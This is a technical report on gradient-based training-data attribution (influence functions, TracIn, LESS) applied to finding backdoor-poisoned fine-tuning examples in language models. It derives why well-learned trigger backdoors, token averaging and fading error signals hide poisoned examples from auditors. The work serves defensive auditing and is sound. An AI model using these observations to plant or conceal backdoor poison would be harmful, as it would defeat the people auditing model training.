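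Klochkov and Liu measured curvature in full models and found it very uneven. For Llama-1 with 7 billion parameters, the average eigenvalue of the Gauss-Newton matrix is about 0.0000057 and the largest is about 1,600. With their damping of 5, at most about 8,000 of the 7 billion directions can have curvature above the damping, so the identity is an excellent approximation in almost every direction. But each eigenvalue is also the average squared size of the model's gradients along its direction, when those gradients are computed on outputs drawn from the model. The direction with the largest eigenvalue accounts for about 4% of the gradients' total squared length, and its correct weight is 321 times smaller than the weight the identity gives it. These figures don't cover LoRA parameters, which may have a different spectrum.

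In the tests by Li and colleagues, the similarity between Hessian-based and Hessian-free scores was mostly confined to LiSSA. That similarity needs another explanation if the damped inverse is not close to a scaled identity. In their test on sentence transformations with Llama-2-7B, the top-ranked training example was of the right kind for 14% of queries with the plain dot product, 15% with LiSSA and 39% with DataInf. With Mistral-7B, the figures were 54%, 54.1% and 32%. DataInf differed from the dot product by more than 20 points with both models, but in opposite directions.

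LiSSA probably agrees with the dot product because it was stopped too soon. Li and colleagues ran it for ten steps, as did Kwon and colleagues, who also found that it reduced to the plain dot product on their larger models. Ten steps add up eleven terms of the series. Where the scaled curvature is small, these terms are nearly equal, so their sum is roughly eleven times the query gradient. With the settings Klochkov and Liu recommend for Llama-1, about 97% of the initial error in the flattest directions would remain after ten steps.

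## TracIn and LESS: comparing gradients without the Hessian

Influence functions estimate how the final model would change if one training example had a different weight. TracIn instead adds up how much the query's loss fell each time training used the example. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) describes this as treating the training set as fixed and following the parameters over time. TracIn computes its estimate as a sum of dot products between gradients, so it needs no inverse Hessian. *LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) adapted the idea to choosing fine-tuning data for language models. It compares only the directions of gradients and accounts for Adam, the optimiser that most fine-tuning uses.

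### The effect of one training step

Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, start from plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) on one example at a time. If step $t$ uses the training example $z$, the parameters become

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t \nabla L(z,\theta_t),$$

where $\eta_t$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. When the step is small, the change in the query's loss is roughly its gradient times the movement of the parameters:

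$$L(q,\theta_{t+1}) - L(q,\theta_t) \approx \nabla L(q,\theta_t)^\top(\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t).$$

Substituting the first equation into the second and reversing the sign gives the fall in the query's loss:

$$L(q,\theta_t) - L(q,\theta_{t+1}) \approx \eta_t\, \nabla L(q,\theta_t)^\top \nabla L(z,\theta_t).$$

The error in this approximation shrinks with the square of the learning rate. Garima and colleagues tested the approximation on a small network for handwritten digits and found a correlation of 0.978 between the predicted and actual changes in loss for 100 test images at each training step.

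A positive score means the step made the query's output more likely. Garima and colleagues call examples with positive scores proponents and those with negative ones opponents. The sign is the reverse of Koh and Liang's, so when the behaviour measure is the loss on a planted wrong answer, poisoned examples should have the highest TracIn scores.

The derivation still holds if the query's loss is replaced by any other differentiable measure of behaviour, such as the logit of a single answer letter. The sign flips again if a higher value means more of the behaviour. So if TracIn ranks examples poorly using the loss on the whole response, it might still rank them well using another measure.

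### From every step to a few checkpoints

The idealised version of TracIn adds up the actual falls in the query's loss over all the steps that used $z$:

$$\text{TracInIdeal}(z,q) = \sum_{t:\,z_t=z} \big(L(q,\theta_t) - L(q,\theta_{t+1})\big).$$

Each training step uses exactly one example, so the scores of all training examples add up to the total drop in the query's loss. If training lowers the loss from 5 to 1, the scores sum to 4. Leave-one-out effects need not add up to this total.

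Real training rarely uses one example per step. With a batch of $b$ examples, there is no obvious way to divide the actual fall in loss among them. The approximation does divide, because the batch gradient is an average, and each example gets $1/b$ of its own dot product. Summing over the steps that used $z$ gives

$$\text{TracIn}(z,q) = \frac1b \sum_{t:\,z\in B_t} \eta_t\, \nabla L(q,\theta_t)^\top \nabla L(z,\theta_t),$$

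where $B_t$ is the batch at step $t$. If the batch size is constant, the factor $1/b$ does not affect the ranking.

This sum still needs the parameters at every step. The "TY" backdoor run that Li and colleagues carried out in 2025 used 5,000 examples in batches of eight for three epochs (passes through the data), which makes 1,875 steps. Replaying all of them for each new query would be impractical, so Garima and colleagues use a few checkpoints instead:

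$$\text{TracInCP}(z,q) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i\, \nabla L(q,\theta_i)^\top \nabla L(z,\theta_i).$$

Here $\theta_i$ are the parameters at checkpoint $i$ and $\eta_i$ is the learning rate in the interval before it. The formula assumes that training visits each example once between checkpoints and keeps the learning rate constant in each interval. One can also read the formula as the effect $z$ would have had if training had used it at each checkpoint, and this reading applies even to examples outside the training set.

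As an illustration, take a model with two parameters, two checkpoints and two training examples, $a$ and $b$.

| Checkpoint | Learning rate | Query gradient | Gradient of $a$ | Gradient of $b$ | Dot product with $a$ | Dot product with $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | (3, 4) | (4, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) | 12 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.05 | (0, 2) | (3, −4) | (0.6, 0.8) | −8 | 1.6 |

The score of $a$ is 0.1 × 12 + 0.05 × (−8) = 0.8, and the score of $b$ is 0.1 × 5 + 0.05 × 1.6 = 0.58. TracIn ranks $a$ first. The second checkpoint alone would rank $b$ first, because by then a step on $a$ would raise the query's loss.

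The choice of checkpoints therefore matters. Garima and colleagues recommend taking them while the loss is falling steadily, and more often where it falls fast. After training converges, gradients are tiny and add little to the sum, and a score from the final model alone may be noisy. In their digit experiment, scores from a checkpoint in mid-training matched the sum over all steps better than scores from the last checkpoint did. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability, also warns that relying on selected checkpoints may make the estimates less accurate.

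Kwon and colleagues compared DataInf with a plain dot product of gradients from only the final model. Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) call this method Grad-Dot in their data attribution library, *dattri*, and treat it as a special case of TracIn. Grad-Dot's poor results on arithmetic word problems may not carry over to TracIn with well-chosen checkpoints.

Garima and colleagues also give a shortcut for computing the dot products. For one token, the gradient of a linear layer is the product of the incoming activations $a$ and the returning error signal $e$, as in K-FAC. The dot product of two such gradients is then

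$$(a^\top a')\,(e^\top e').$$

For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, this takes about 8,200 multiplications instead of 16.8 million. It also means two tokens score highly only if both their activations and their error signals are alike. For responses of several tokens, the dot product averages these terms over every pair of tokens, one from each response.

### Near copies

An example with many near-copies can have a leave-one-out effect close to zero. TracIn still gives each copy credit for the training steps that used it, which Garima and colleagues regard as an advantage.

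Leaving out the Hessian probably helps when looking for planted poison. In the earlier example, 250 poisoned gradients pointed the same way, and the query's gradient had equal components in their direction and in a clean example's direction. The exact inverse Hessian scored the clean example far above all the poisoned ones, while the dot product gives them all the same score.

Xia and colleagues list the same property as a limitation for choosing training data. Two duplicates would get the same high score, as if adding the second would help as much as adding the first. They also note that this kind of score allows counterfactual reasoning about only one step at a time. If step 10 had used a different example, every later step would have started from different parameters, but TracIn's score leaves out the effects of those changes.

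### TracIn's test on mislabelled images

The TracIn paper mainly tested whether the method could find wrong labels. Garima and colleagues used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes. They trained a classifier on the correct labels, then changed 10% of the labels, each to the wrong class to which the classifier gave the highest probability. A network trained on the altered set reached 87.0% accuracy on test images, down from 93.4%.

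They ranked the training images by self-influence, which is the TracIn score of an example when the query is that same example:

$$\text{TracInCP}(z,z) = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\eta_i\,\lVert\nabla L(z,\theta_i)\rVert^2.$$

Training on a mislabelled frog image works against what the model learns from other frog images, so the mislabelled image's gradient should stay large for longer. Using only the last layer and every 30th checkpoint, TracIn placed more than 80% of the mislabelled images in the first 20% of its ranking. Influence functions and representer points placed less than half of them in the first 20% of theirs. The network eventually fitted 99.6% of its training labels, including most of the wrong ones, so the earlier checkpoints probably supplied much of the signal. Different checkpoints also revealed different errors, with the 30th finding more mislabelled deer and frogs and the 150th finding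 more mislabelled trucks.

The result does not hold in every setting. Deng and colleagues tried to find wrong labels with a different network, trained on only 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. Only TRAK, which combines projected gradients from several separately trained models, did better than chance.

Finding these wrong labels is also quite different from tracing a backdoor. Self-influence measures only the size of each example's own gradient, without comparing different examples. The wrong labels followed no trigger, and the images did not come in matched clean and mislabelled pairs. Although a mislabelled frog resembles correctly labelled frogs, the method could find it by its large gradient, without any query. But a backdoored model may have learned its poisoned examples so well that their gradients are small.

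Garima and colleagues compared queries with other training examples only as illustrations. For encyclopedia entries and photographs, they first removed the training examples that the model misclassified, because those examples had such large gradients that they ranked as strong proponents or opponents of many different queries. A dot product ranks examples partly by the size of their gradients, which is one of the things LESS changes.

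### The LESS algorithm

LESS stands for "low-rank gradient similarity search". Xia and colleagues designed it for the case where a developer has a large pool of instructions with responses, and a handful of examples of a target task. The goal is to choose the part of the pool that will best teach the task. The procedure has six steps:

1. Fine-tune a model with LoRA on a random 5% of the pool for four epochs, and save a checkpoint after each.
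2. At every checkpoint, compute the gradient of each example in the pool and convert it into the step that Adam would take with it.
3. Use a random projection to shorten each of these vectors to 8,192 numbers, and store them.
4. Compute the plain gradients of the target examples at the same checkpoints, shorten them with the same projection, and average them within each subtask.
5. Take the cosine similarity between the vectors from steps 3 and 4, multiply it by the average learning rate of that epoch, and add up the results over the checkpoints.
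6. Give each example in the pool its highest score on any subtask, select the top 5%, and fine-tune the desired model on those.

For a single query, the score is

$$\text{LESS}(z,q) = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\bar\eta_i\,\cos\!\big(\nabla L(q,\theta_i),\,\Gamma(z,\theta_i)\big),$$

where $\bar\eta_i$ is the average learning rate in epoch $i$ and $\Gamma$ is the Adam step. Attribution needs only this score, not the final selection. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026) likewise separates the two, feeding LESS scores into its own selection algorithms.

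The warm-up in step 1 avoids a circular problem. The scores are used to select training examples, but they depend on checkpoints, which themselves depend on the training examples. Skipping the warm-up and using plain gradients from the original Llama-2-7B gave an average of 46.2 over three benchmarks, hardly better than random selection at 46.0. With the warm-up, the average was 49.3 using four checkpoints and 47.8 using one.

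An auditor tracing a fault in a finished model doesn't have this circular problem, because the training set is already fixed. The auditor can use the checkpoints and optimiser records from the actual run if they still exist.

### Random projection

Each of the 8,192 entries in a projected vector is the sum of the original vector's entries after each is multiplied by a random +1 or −1. The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma (1984) guarantees that such projections approximately preserve dot products, up to a constant factor, if the new vectors have enough entries. With 8,192 entries, the typical error in the dot product of two vectors of length 1 is about 0.01 after rescaling.

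Projection error affects comparisons between closely matched examples less than this figure suggests. The same random matrix projects every gradient, so two nearly identical gradients receive nearly the same error. Before normalisation, the error in the difference between their scores shrinks in proportion to the difference between the gradients. The projection can still reverse which example scores higher if the query's gradient is almost perpendicular to that difference.

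Projection greatly reduces storage. Xia and colleagues used rank-128 LoRA corrections, with 135 million trainable parameters in Llama-2-7B. The full gradients for a pool of about 270,000 examples at four checkpoints would take roughly 290 terabytes at two bytes per number, while the projected vectors took 17.7 gigabytes. Computing the projected vectors took 48 hours on one A100 graphics processor, after which scoring the pool for a new task took less than a minute. Garima and colleagues had already suggested random projection for TracIn, with normally distributed random numbers instead of signs.

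### Why only the training gradient is adjusted for Adam

Adam keeps two running averages for each parameter: $m$, the average of recent gradients, and $v$, the average of their squares. With $g = \nabla L(z,\theta)$, it computes

$$m' = \frac{\beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)g}{1-\beta_1^t}, \qquad v' = \frac{\beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)g^2}{1-\beta_2^t}, \qquad \Gamma(z,\theta) = \frac{m'}{\sqrt{v'+\epsilon}},$$

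and moves the parameters by $-\eta\,\Gamma$. The constants $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set how slowly the averages change, and $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Putting this movement into the same approximation as before gives

$$L(q,\theta_t) - L(q,\theta_{t+1}) \approx \eta_t\,\nabla L(q,\theta_t)^\top\,\Gamma(z,\theta_t).$$

The optimiser determines how the training example changes the parameters. The query doesn't change them, and its gradient is the slope of its loss at the current parameter values, so it doesn't depend on the optimiser.

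For instance, suppose the training gradient and $\sqrt{v'}$ are both (10, 0.1). Ignoring the running average $m$, Adam's step is (1, 1). If the query's gradient is (1, 2), its loss falls by 3 times the learning rate. Rescaling the query's gradient as well would turn it into (0.1, 20) and wrongly predict a fall of 20.1 times the learning rate.

Dividing by $\sqrt{v'}$ partly resembles applying an inverse Hessian, because it gives less weight to parameters with consistently large gradients. But Adam treats each parameter separately and divides by a square root, so LESS does not estimate the effect of retraining without an example.

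Adam's step also contains a part that comes from the old average $m$ rather than the individual example. *Efficient Data Selection at Scale via Influence Distillation* (2025) writes this part as a separate vector. With the usual setting $\beta_1 = 0.9$, the old average has nine times the weight of the example's own gradient. Suppose two examples have exactly opposite gradients, $m$ is perpendicular to them and equally long, and $v'$ is the same for every parameter. Their Adam steps then have a cosine of 0.98, so they point in almost the same direction. If $m$ is a tenth as long, the cosine is −0.10. Gradients from different batches partly cancel in the average, so $m$ is often much shorter than a single gradient, but the shared part may still blur differences between examples.

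The adjustment made only a modest difference. In a comparison that used the whole pool for the warm-up, selection averaged 49.7 with plain gradients and 50.5 with Adam steps, while random selection averaged 46.0. Plain gradients did slightly better than Adam steps on one of the three benchmarks.

### Why cosine replaced the dot product

The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product divided by both lengths:

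$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u^\top v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

Cosine similarity ranges from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. In the two-checkpoint example, without the Adam adjustment, the cosines are 0.6 and −0.8 for $a$, and 1 and 0.8 for $b$. Weighting them by the learning rates and adding them gives 0.02 for $a$ and 0.14 for $b$. The dot product ranked $a$ first only because $a$'s gradients are four to five times as long as $b$'s.

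Xia and colleagues switched to cosine because of an effect of response length. The gradient of a response is an average over its tokens, and longer responses tend to have smaller gradients, so the dot product favours short responses. When they used the dot product to choose data for BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, the selected responses averaged 19 tokens, compared with 101 for cosine and 105 for random selection. Across their three benchmarks, models trained on the dot-product selections scored 45.7 on average, slightly worse than random selection.

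However, the cosine score no longer estimates a change in loss, because it ignores gradient size. An example that the model already fits almost perfectly barely moves the parameters, but its cosine score can be as high as that of an example that moves them a lot. Ignoring size may help find poison that the model has learned well, since the small gradients of such examples would add little to a dot product.

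Cosine similarity leaves the averaging over tokens in place, however, because it rescales the whole gradient without changing how much each token contributes to its direction. Xia and colleagues suggest that scoring tokens separately would be the proper remedy, since some gradients within a response are helpful and others are not, but they considered this too computationally demanding. Scoring tokens separately could matter a great deal in the mug-and-gorilla example, where the wrong answer is one token after a long explanation.

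Cosine similarity also rules out the self-influence test that Garima and colleagues used. As Deng and colleagues point out, the cosine of a gradient with itself is always 1, so every example gets the same score and the ranking is no better than a random guess. This argument does not apply exactly to LESS because of its Adam adjustment.

### LESS's test on choosing instruction data

Xia and colleagues drew their pool from four collections, two built largely from existing language datasets and two made up of open-ended requests with human-written answers. They chose data for the benchmarks BBH, MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) and TydiQA (questions about a passage, in nine languages). They then fine-tuned three models on the selected 5% and compared them with models fine-tuned on a random 5% or on the whole pool.

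| Training data for Llama-2-7B | MMLU | TydiQA | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 51.6 | 54.0 | 43.2 |
| Random 5% | 46.5 | 52.7 | 38.9 |
| 5% by representation similarity | 45.0 | 46.8 | 36.7 |
| 5% by LESS | 50.2 | 56.2 | 41.5 |

LESS beat random selection on all nine pairs of model and benchmark, by 0.6 to 3.7 points, and beat training on the whole pool on five of them. Representation similarity, which compares hidden activations instead of gradients, did worse than random selection on all three benchmarks with Llama-2-7B. LESS remains a standard baseline. *LESSER* (2026) compares its method, which uses only gradients from the output layer, with LESS on 20 pairs of model and task.

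Data that LESS selected using Llama-2-7B also worked well for training Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B, sometimes better than data selected using those models themselves. This is convenient for developers, but it suggests that LESS finds examples that are useful to many models, whereas attribution concerns what one particular model learned from its own training set.

Xia and colleagues conclude that LESS finds examples requiring the same kind of reasoning as the target. For a Bengali question about a passage, LESS chose an English example of the same task, while word matching and representation similarity chose Bengali examples of other tasks. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, dispute this interpretation and attribute much of the similarity to answer format.

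On either reading, the task did not require LESS to tell poison from matched clean data, because Xia and colleagues planted no poison in the pool and created no matched pairs. The goal was to choose about 13,500 examples that improved a benchmark score, so a method could do well while often confusing two nearly identical examples. A few wrong choices among thousands would probably have little effect on the score, but an auditor looking for poison needs to get those choices right.

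### The four methods compared

The storage figures below are for one training example at one checkpoint, with rank-4 LoRA on Llama-2-7B. In this setup, Li and colleagues measured 8.0 megabytes for TracIn and 32 kilobytes for LESS. DataInf uses gradients of the same length as TracIn's.

| Method | Use of curvature | Checkpoints | Normalisation | Storage | Intended use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | Inverse Hessian or an approximation | Final model | None | One corrected vector per query, plus any stored curvature or gradients | Explaining predictions, debugging models, finding errors in data |
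| DataInf | Average of simple inverses, layer by layer | Final model | None | About 8 MB, or recompute the gradient for each query | Finding influential or mislabelled examples after LoRA fine-tuning |
| TracIn | None | Several, weighted by learning rate | None | About 8 MB, less with random projection | Explaining predictions, finding mislabelled examples |
| LESS | None, but Adam rescales each parameter | Four from a warm-up run, weighted by learning rate | Cosine | 32 KB | Choosing fine-tuning data for a target task |

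## Mathematics of scoring two nearly identical examples

A gradient-based method has to rank a clean example and its poisoned twin by the differences between their gradients. The chain rule splits a score into three parts, which shows where the trigger and the wrong answer enter the score and why their effect can be small.

### The three-part factorisation

It is easiest to start with a single token, the answer letter. Given an input $x$ (the prompt and the response so far), the model computes a list of logits, one for each possible next token, and converts them into probabilities $p(x)$. The training loss depends on the parameters only through these logits. Its gradient is therefore a product of two things: how the loss changes with each logit, written $s_\ell$, and how each logit changes with each parameter, a matrix called the Jacobian and written $J_x$. The same holds for the behaviour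 measure on the query:

$$\nabla L(z) = J_x^\top s_\ell(z), \qquad \nabla B(q) = J_q^\top s_B(q).$$

An attribution method puts some matrix $R$ between the two gradients. For a plain dot product or one TracIn checkpoint, $R$ is the identity times a constant. For influence functions it is the inverse Hessian, and for DataInf the average of simple inverses. Substituting the gradients gives

$$\text{score}(z,q) = -\,s_B(q)^\top\; \underbrace{J_q R J_x^\top}_{K(q,x)}\; s_\ell(z).$$

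The behaviour signal $s_B$ depends only on the query and the chosen behaviour measure. The interaction $K$ measures how strongly a change at the training input carries over to the query. The error signal $s_\ell$ comes from the training example and describes how its loss pushes the logits. With this sign convention, a positive score means that more weight on $z$ raises $B$.

*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) shows that, for the usual loss, the error signal is the model's probabilities minus the target. Suppose the model gives A a probability of 0.1 and B a probability of 0.9. With A listed first, the error signal is $(0.1, -0.1)$ if the training text has B and $(-0.9, 0.9)$ if it has A. The behaviour signal for the logit of A is $(1, 0)$, however confident the model is.

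Ren and Sutherland (2025) used a decomposition of this kind in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* to study how learning one example changes a model's predictions on others. Li and colleagues (2026) introduced $R$ when they extended the decomposition to other ways of responding to a change in the training data. TracIn adds up one such product per checkpoint. LESS fits the formula only loosely because it uses cosine similarity and adjusts for Adam.

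The interaction has a simple form if training changes only the model's last layer. That layer multiplies the hidden activations $h$ by a weight matrix, so with a plain dot product $K$ is the number $h_q^\top h_x$ times the identity. Representation similarity makes a comparison of this kind but leaves out both signals. Li and colleagues tested adding them back on 5,000 science questions, 500 of which had a wrong answer letter. Representation similarity alone had an AUPRC of 0.100, which is chance. With both signals, the AUPRC reached 0.984 at the best layer.

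Adding either signal alone gave an AUPRC of 0.052 at three of the four layers tested. Li and colleagues conclude that neither signal is enough on its own, but 0.052 is the lowest AUPRC possible for this set, which means the wrong answers were ranked at the bottom. A single signal therefore did separate them, but with the sign reversed.

### The gap between a poisoned example and its twin

The gap formula below and the worked numbers after it were made for this report and are simple derivations from the published formulas above.

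Write $K_p$ and $s_p$ for the interaction and error signal of the poisoned example, and $K_c$ and $s_c$ for those of its clean twin. Subtracting one score from the other gives

$$\text{gap} = \underbrace{-\,s_B^\top K_p\,(s_p - s_c)}_{\text{error signals differ}} \;\; \underbrace{-\,s_B^\top (K_p - K_c)\, s_c}_{\text{inputs differ}}.$$

The trigger is part of the input, so it changes the interaction. The wrong answer is the training target, so it changes the error signal. The separation isn't perfect, because the trigger also affects the model's prediction, and the prediction is part of the error signal. With A as the planted answer and B as the correct one,

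$$s_p - s_c = (e_B - e_A) + (p_p - p_c),$$

where $e_A$ is a list with 1 for A and 0 for everything else. The first bracket is the changed answer. It never changes during training. The second is the difference that the trigger makes to the model's prediction. It starts near zero, because an untrained trigger means nothing to the model. Once the model has learned to answer A with the trigger and B without it, the second bracket is close to $e_A - e_B$ and the two cancel. The better the model has learned the backdoor, the less the two error signals differ.

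The table shows this for two possible answers, using the logit of A as the behaviour measure and setting both interactions to the identity.

| Stage of training | P(A) with trigger | P(A) without | Poisoned score | Clean score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | −0.10 | 1.00 |
| Backdoor learned | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.20 |
| Backdoor learned very well | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.02 |

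The gap falls by a factor of 50 from the first row to the last, even though the model in the last row has the strongest backdoor.

Suppose that in the middle row the query, which contains the trigger, interacts more strongly with the poisoned input than with the clean one, say 1 against 0.8. The gap between their scores then falls slightly, from 0.20 to 0.18. The interaction multiplies each example's error signal, and the clean twin's signal has the opposite sign to the poisoned example's. A weaker interaction therefore moves the clean score toward zero, which brings it closer to the poisoned score.

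### Averaging over the response

Because the loss averages over the response, the gradient for a response of $T$ tokens is

$$\nabla L(z) = \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T} J_t^\top s_t.$$

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) points out that the input for each response token is the prompt plus all the response tokens before it. If two examples have the same prompt and their responses differ only in the last token, the answer letter, then every earlier token has the same input and target in both examples, and therefore the same gradient. The difference between the two examples' gradients comes entirely from the last token, and averaging over the $T$ response tokens divides that difference by $T$.

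Suppose the response has 30 tokens, and the model gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each. On the answer token alone, the poisoned example would score 0.5 and the clean one −0.5, a gap of 1. Over the whole response the gap is 1/30, or about 0.033.

Dividing by 30 would not change the ranking if every score shrank equally. The problem is the other 29 tokens, whose contributions are the same for both twins but vary from pair to pair, since one pair is about mugs and another about magnets. If each of these tokens adds an independent random amount with a standard deviation of 1, the average over the response has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{29}/30$, or about 0.18, and the gap between twins is only 0.19 standard deviations. If the 29 contributions are perfectly correlated, the standard deviation is 0.97 and the gap is only 0.03 standard deviations. Each poisoned example still ranks above its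 own twin, but it may rank well below clean examples about other subjects.

A trigger in the prompt behaves differently, because it is part of the input for all 30 tokens. Its effect on the gradient can appear in every term of the sum, so averaging doesn't necessarily dilute it. But benign-trigger examples share this effect, so it does not single out the poison. (Tokens after the answer letter, such as a full stop, also have slightly different gradients, because the letter is part of their input.)

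Token dilution can occur in training as well as in scoring. If training averages the loss over tokens, the answer letter gets only a thirtieth of the weight in a training step, so a small gap between the two examples' scores accurately reflects that step. *PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark for poisoned instruction data, shows a similar effect. In its main setting, the loss covers only the response. Adding the instruction tokens, which have the same structure in clean and poisoned examples, cut the attack's average success rate from 38.6% to 17.7%. *PoisonForge* attributes this drop to much of the gradient going toward predicting harmless instructions.

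### Fading error signals

The shrinking scores in the table follow from a general property of the loss. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, compare the usual loss on a token, $-\log p$, with the negative log-odds, $-\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The two gradients point in the same direction and differ only in length:

$$\nabla(-\log p) = (1-p)\,\nabla\!\left(-\log\tfrac{p}{1-p}\right).$$

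The factor $1-p$ goes to zero as the model becomes confident. Yu and colleagues also prove that the length of the usual error signal always lies between about $1-p$ and $1.41(1-p)$. If the model gives an answer letter a probability of 0.999 and a word in the explanation 0.5, the word's error signal is several hundred times as long as the letter's. The answer letter then adds almost nothing to the gradient, even though it may be the only token that matters to the auditor.

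Cosine similarity doesn't repair this, since it leaves the balance between tokens within a gradient unchanged.

In *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) call the effect a low-loss penalty. They prove that, for a model with a single output and a suitable loss, such as the logistic loss, an example with a lower loss always has a shorter error signal. This does not always hold for models with several outputs.

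They demonstrated the penalty on a task that should have been easy. They trained image classifiers on 10,000 photographs of frogs and airplanes, plus 150 handwritten zeros labeled "airplane". The classifiers learned to call every test zero an airplane, so the planted images clearly caused this. Yet influence functions ranked the planted images with an AUPRC of only 0.029, where chance is about 0.015. The median loss on the zeros was often several orders of magnitude below the median on the photographs. Since zeros look nothing like frogs or airplanes, the result shows that fading error signals are enough to hide poisoned examples even when they don't resemble clean ones.

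TracInCP, the version of TracIn that uses checkpoints, did better, with an AUPRC of 0.309. Hammoudeh and Lowd explain that methods that cover all of training include moments when the loss on the planted images was still high. In the table of gaps above, a checkpoint from before the model learns the backdoor can contribute a gap of 1.00, while one from the end contributes 0.02, which fits this explanation.

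Fading depends on the model being able to fit both twins. If the prompts are identical and only the answers differ, the model can't fit both, because it gives the same probabilities whenever it sees the same input. The second bracket in the difference between the error signals is then zero, and the signals differ by $e_B - e_A$ however long training lasts. Twins that differ in a trigger can both reach a low loss, so in this respect a conditional backdoor is harder to trace than plain wrong answers.

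Yu and colleagues tested the remedies for dilution and fading together. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, such as that a made-up function always returns a certain made-up token. One setting had 50 facts with 50 documents each, plus 2,500 short distractors that copied the wording of the test questions but were about other functions. For each question, a method had to search all 5,000 documents for the 50 that taught the answer.

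| Score, using the plain dot product of gradients | Share of the 50 documents in the top 50 |
|---|---|
| Usual loss, all tokens | 0.01 |
| Usual loss, ten highest-scoring tokens of each document | 0.30 |
| Negative log-odds, all tokens | 0.35 |
| Negative log-odds, ten highest-scoring tokens | 1.00 |

The usual score performed exactly at chance, and correcting both problems raised it to perfect recall, so the gradients already contained the evidence. But the task was easier than telling nearly identical examples apart, because each function had its own name, and a keyword search also did well. A task based on sorting rules remained harder even with both corrections.

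### A query loss over the whole response

The query's behaviour signal can hide the answer in the same way. If the behaviour measure is the loss on the whole response, the score sums contributions from every token of the query, and low-probability tokens again have the longest signals.

Suppose the query's response has 29 explanation tokens with a probability of 0.5 each, followed by the planted letter with a probability of 0.9. If each token's weight is $1-p$, the letter has 0.1 out of a total of 14.6, or 0.7%. If the training example has the same probabilities, comparing its letter with the query's letter accounts for about one part in 21,000 of the combined weight. This overstates the problem somewhat, because the interaction between unrelated tokens may be close to zero, but explanations written in the same style are related.

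If the behaviour measure is the logit of the planted letter, the signal is 1 for that letter and 0 for everything else. This removes the explanation from the query's side and stops the query's signal from fading. The training gradient is still averaged over tokens and still contains the factor $1-p$. A better behaviour measure can therefore solve only part of the problem, although Li and colleagues found that it made a large difference for some methods. In the test by Yu and colleagues, every query already concerned a single answer token, and the plain dot product still did no better than chance.

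### Why a small gap ruins a ranking

What matters for a ranking is the size of the gap compared with the spread of the scores. A simple model shows how large it needs to be. Suppose 4,750 clean examples have normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1, and 250 poisoned examples have the same distribution shifted up by $d$. The top 250 places begin at the score $t$ for which

$$4{,}750\,\big(1-\Phi(t)\big) + 250\,\big(1-\Phi(t-d)\big) = 250,$$

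where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$. Solving for $t$ gives the share of poison in the top 250. The AUROC is $\Phi(d/\sqrt2)$.

| Gap $d$, in standard deviations | Poison in the top 250 | Share | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 or 13 | 5% | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 18 | 7% | 0.56 |
| 1 | 57 | 23% | 0.76 |
| 3 | 193 | 77% | 0.98 |

The 30-token example gave a gap of about 0.2 standard deviations. At that gap, an auditor who read the top 250 examples would find five or six more poisoned ones than in a random sample of the same size. Even at a gap of 1, more than three quarters of the list is clean, because clean examples outnumber poisoned ones by 19 to 1, so the small fraction of clean examples with high scores is still many examples. The gap has to be about 1.9 for half of the top 250 to be poisoned, and about 4.4 for 95%.

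Averaging over many queries can help. If the random part of the scores were independent from query to query, averaging over 100 queries would increase a gap of 0.2 standard deviations to 2, and about half of the top 250 examples would be poisoned. But some of the variation comes from the training examples themselves, such as differences in the length of their gradients, and more queries won't remove it.

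Real scores may not be normally distributed either. If the clean scores have a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution, more clean examples will reach the top of the list than the table shows.

### Similar text does not guarantee similar gradients

Gradients can distinguish examples that look alike, because changing the answer changes the error signal. When the prompts are identical and there are only two possible answers, A and B, their error signals always point in exactly opposite directions. For example, if the model gives A a probability of 0.1 and B a probability of 0.9, the error signal is $(-0.9, 0.9)$ when the training answer is A and $(0.1, -0.1)$ when it is B. If the response is only the answer letter, the gradients of the two examples have a cosine of −1, even though their text is almost the same.

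For longer responses, the cosine depends on how well the model predicts the shared tokens. Suppose each twin's response has 30 tokens, all with gradients of length 1, and the gradients of different tokens are perpendicular. The twins have the same gradients on the 29 shared tokens and opposite gradients on the last, so the cosine is $(29-1)/30$, or 0.93. If the model predicts the shared tokens well and their gradients have length 0.1, they contribute 0.29 to the dot product instead of 29, and the cosine becomes $(0.29-1)/1.29$, or −0.55, even though the text is the same.

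The factorisation gives conditions under which the gap is small, but finding out how often real models meet them requires measuring actual gradients and scores.

### Redundancy among poisoned examples

A toy calculation shows how small leave-one-out effects become when many poisoned examples teach the same thing. Let a single number $w$ be the strength of the planted behaviour. Each poisoned example has the loss $(1-w)^2$, which is lowest at full strength, and the clean data contribute $10w^2$, which is lowest at zero. With $m$ poisoned examples, training settles at

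$$w = \frac{m}{m+10}.$$

A single poisoned example gives a strength of 0.091, and removing it lowers the strength to zero. With 250 poisoned examples the strength is 0.962, and removing one lowers it by 0.00015, about 600 times less. The 250 separate effects add up to 0.037, or 4% of the examples' combined effect.

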